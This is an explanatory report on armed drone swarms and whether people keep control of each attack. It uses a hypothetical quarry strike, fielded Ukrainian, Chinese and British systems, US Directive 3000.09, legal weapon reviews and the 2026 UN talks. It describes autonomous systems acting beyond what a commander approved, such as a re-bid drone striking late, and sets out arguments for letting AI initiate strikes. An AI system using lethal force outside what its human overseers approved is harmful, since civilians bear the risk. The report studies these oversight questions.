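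Designers can also make some of these decisions years before a mission. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, compares two existing weapon systems. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write limits for each new mission, and a person has to insert a physical key before the system can fire a missile. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system choose among preprogrammed modes. Verbruggen relays an argument that Aegis therefore reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers. She expects swarm operators to work mostly from playbooks of ready-made behaviors, which would put them in much the same position as Patriot operators.

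### How coordination can change an approved attack

Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands in a disused quarry, and a commander has six armed drones in the air. At 14:00 the commander approves one attack, by drone 3 at 14:05. Soldiers are holding back traffic on the road beside the quarry until 14:10.

The drones assign tasks by bidding, as in the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). At 14:03 the others stop receiving drone 3's messages and treat it as lost. They bid again for the launcher, and drone 5 wins, although it cannot arrive before 14:12. By then a bus has stopped beside the quarry. Every drone has followed its program, and the target is still the one the commander chose, but the commander assessed the risk to civilians for a strike at 14:05.

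If drone 3 has lost only its radio, it strikes at 14:05 as planned. Drone 5, which has received no report of the strike, attacks the same spot seven minutes later, when medics may be treating the wounded.

The result depends on what the commander approved. If the approval specifies only the launcher, any drone can act on it at any time. If it specifies drone 3 and expires at 14:06, drone 5 has to ask again, which protects the bus but may give the launcher time to drive away. A compromise would let any drone strike, but not after 14:10. Each drone could check that deadline on its own clock, even out of contact, and the deadline would have stopped drone 5 in both versions. It would not help if the soldiers let the traffic through early.

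The commander might see the bus and try to call off the attack, but a stop order can arrive late or not at all. A safer design is a permission to strike that expires unless renewed, like the permission to fly in a civil swarm, so that a drone out of contact holds its fire. But an enemy can then prevent the attack by jamming the link. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a reason to delegate the decision to strike entirely to the drones.

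### What fielded and tested systems do

Small groups of Ukrainian drones provide the best evidence from combat, although much of it comes from manufacturers. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), reprinted from The Economist, describes Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering. Its drones fly themselves to a chosen area and communicate by radio while they wait for orders. The operator identifies the targets and decides whether to strike. One National Guard operator said the system had been highly effective.

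Another Ukrainian firm, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically, so the operator seems to authorize the strike by choosing the target. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

Nemyx, made by the US-based company Auterion, goes further. The operator selects a target, and the software handles the rest of the attack. If the enemy shoots down one drone, another automatically takes over its target, much as drone 5 did at the quarry. The Straits Times article suggests that Nemyx may already be in use in Ukraine. The article also describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can act out of turn if it loses sight of the drone ahead, and can cause the drones behind it to do the same.

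None of this shows that the Ukrainian groups are decentralized, since drones that exchange messages may still receive their tasks from one program at the operator's station. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale up. In March, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones, but their number is not evidence that the drones coordinated with one another.

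The evidence for China's Atlas system is much weaker. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage that the state broadcaster CCTV aired on 25 March. One person supposedly controls up to 96 drones from a command vehicle. Atlas allegedly identified the enemy command vehicle among three similar-looking targets by itself, launched drones and hit it. If that is accurate, the software chose the target within an area that people had set up. The footage does not establish whether the operator approved the strike or could have stopped it. Chinese sources also claim that each drone makes its own decisions, which would suggest some decentralized control. But SlashGear points out that all the information about Atlas comes from state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has independently verified any of these capabilities.

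The British evidence is more reliable but covers the use of force in less detail. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, reports that the Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones and plans more in 2026 and 2027. The trials covered battlefield tasks such as reconnaissance. Dstl's account describes no strikes, so it is unclear who would decide on them. Dstl calls the method "collective control", and a brigadier it quotes defines true swarms as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups". Both phrases could describe either a swarm run by a central dispatcher or one in which each robot follows local rules.

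### Verbruggen on the limits of control

Verbruggen wrote her paper for a European network of think tanks that includes the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She was addressing policymakers in the European Union, which had begun to fund military research on swarms. Much of her evidence about commands and timing comes from Kolling and colleagues' survey and the studies of neglect benevolence, so her paper does not independently confirm their findings. She adds an analysis of the military consequences.

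Armed forces want swarms that keep working when an enemy jams their communications, but Verbruggen argues that the decentralized swarms best able to resist disruption are also harder to predict. Neglect benevolence is a particular problem in war because many missions require quick decisions or constant control. She also cites researchers who think aborting a mission might be difficult once a swarm has begun to act dangerously.

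Unarmed swarms can create some of the same dangers. A reconnaissance swarm may supply the information that leads to a deadly attack, or stray into another country's airspace. Its own operator may struggle to tell what it is doing, and an adversary knows even less. The adversary probably cannot tell whether the swarm is armed, and may respond as if it is.

Verbruggen insists that people must remain fully accountable for what such systems do, but she asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the weapon. The pilot in command of a civil swarm would face the same problem after an accident.

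In 2019 she thought that operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but small coordinating groups were in combat within about six years. Those groups are far smaller than the swarms she had in mind, and their operators direct them more closely. She found little earlier research on how swarms work and how armed forces might use them. The few studies she lists include *Change in the Air*, David Hambling's 2018 report on armed drones for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

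### Does a person have to control each attack?

People who favor delegation argue that human control can come mostly before the attack. Commanders set the area, the time limit and the kind of target. Engineers test the weapon, crews train with it, and legal advisers assess the planned use before launch. Verbruggen lists measures of this kind throughout a weapon's life. A final approval may add little to these measures, because an operator who has seen a hundred correct requests can approve the next one without looking closely.

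Speed is the other main argument. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In a new chapter on the future, the military anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the new chapter.

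Opponents reply that setting limits for a mission is not the same as deciding on a particular attack. Human Rights Watch objects in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) that a machine would determine where, when and against what to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many governments and civil society groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that operate without "meaningful human control". Verbruggen found no agreement on what that phrase requires. On a strict reading, a person has to understand each attack and be able to stop it. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, also wants people to make the final decision to use force, and according to Bloomberg this contributed to its falling-out with the Pentagon.

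The strict reading, under which an operator must approve each attack, would slow a swarm down considerably. If the operator needs 30 seconds to understand each attack and twenty drones need approval at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Critics can reasonably accept that delay as necessary for control, but a crew trying to stop incoming missiles could not.

Mission limits are most convincing when the area contains only military targets for a short, known period, as it might on the open sea, and much less convincing in a town. In civil flying, a boundary protects people by keeping aircraft away from them. Civilians inside an armed swarm's boundary don't have that protection, so their safety depends on how well the drones identify targets and whether anyone can intervene in time.

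### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Bloomberg. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Both sides of the argument can read "appropriate" in their favor, because a commander could exercise that judgment when setting up the mission or immediately before a strike.

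Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive aims to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful, and lists communications problems, software errors and cyberattacks among their possible causes. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, Army Recognition reports. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

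Under the definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target. A swarm whose operator picks the target would therefore probably not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the drones decide among themselves which of them attacks and when. The quarry mission could then go ahead without the senior review.

According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research. The outlet notes that early research includes field experiments. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) how it applied the review process to any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether an armed swarm has passed a review.

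The Pentagon last published a revision of its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, and Horowitz described the changes as relatively minor. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. As of early December, there was no public report of a new version.

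In a letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems. He asked for answers by 26 June. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

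### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. They are supposed to begin while the weapon is still under study or development.

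Reviewing a weapon from its test results works best when the weapon behaves in much the same way each time. A reviewer can study test results for one type of missile and assume that other missiles of that type will perform similarly. Test results for a swarm are a weaker guide because, as Verbruggen points out, most tests leave out the noise and changing conditions that make swarms unpredictable. Jamming, terrain or another swarm could make the swarm behave differently than it did in testing.

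Suppose each drone independently has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular bus for a military vehicle. The table shows the chance that the swarm attacks the bus under two rules.

| Rule | 10 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One identification is enough | 9.6% | 33% |
| At least two drones must agree | 0.4% | 6.1% |

Reviewers considering a swarm of ten drones might reasonably approve the second rule, but forty of the same drones, running the same software, would be about 14 times as likely to attack the bus. The real risk could be higher even with ten, because drones with identical cameras and programs tend to make the same mistakes, and a second identification then adds little protection.

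Reviewers could limit their approval to a maximum group size, a software version and particular environments, and require another review if any of these changed. That would be slower than many armed forces want. A September 2026 US memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, asks for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not cover swarms, but under a similar rule for them, someone would have to decide whether adding thirty drones counted as a material change.

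A weapon that passes its review can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. Commanders and their legal advisers therefore also have to assess each planned attack, and to do that they need to know roughly what the swarm will do at that place and time.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch said that India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular had repeatedly blocked negotiations on binding rules. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

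The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Beforehand, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although it uses coordinated drones, LB.ua (2026) reports.

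As part of the compromise, the countries agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop it and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution approved by a General Assembly committee in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but the mandate does not guarantee new binding rules.

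The drafters will have to decide whether a swarm is one weapon or many. If they write rules for individual drones, a requirement that a person choose every target could still permit drone 5's late attack on the quarry, because the commander chose the launcher as the target. A rule for the whole swarm could also require a person to approve any change in the timing or number of attacks, but this would restrict the coordination that makes swarms attractive to armed forces.
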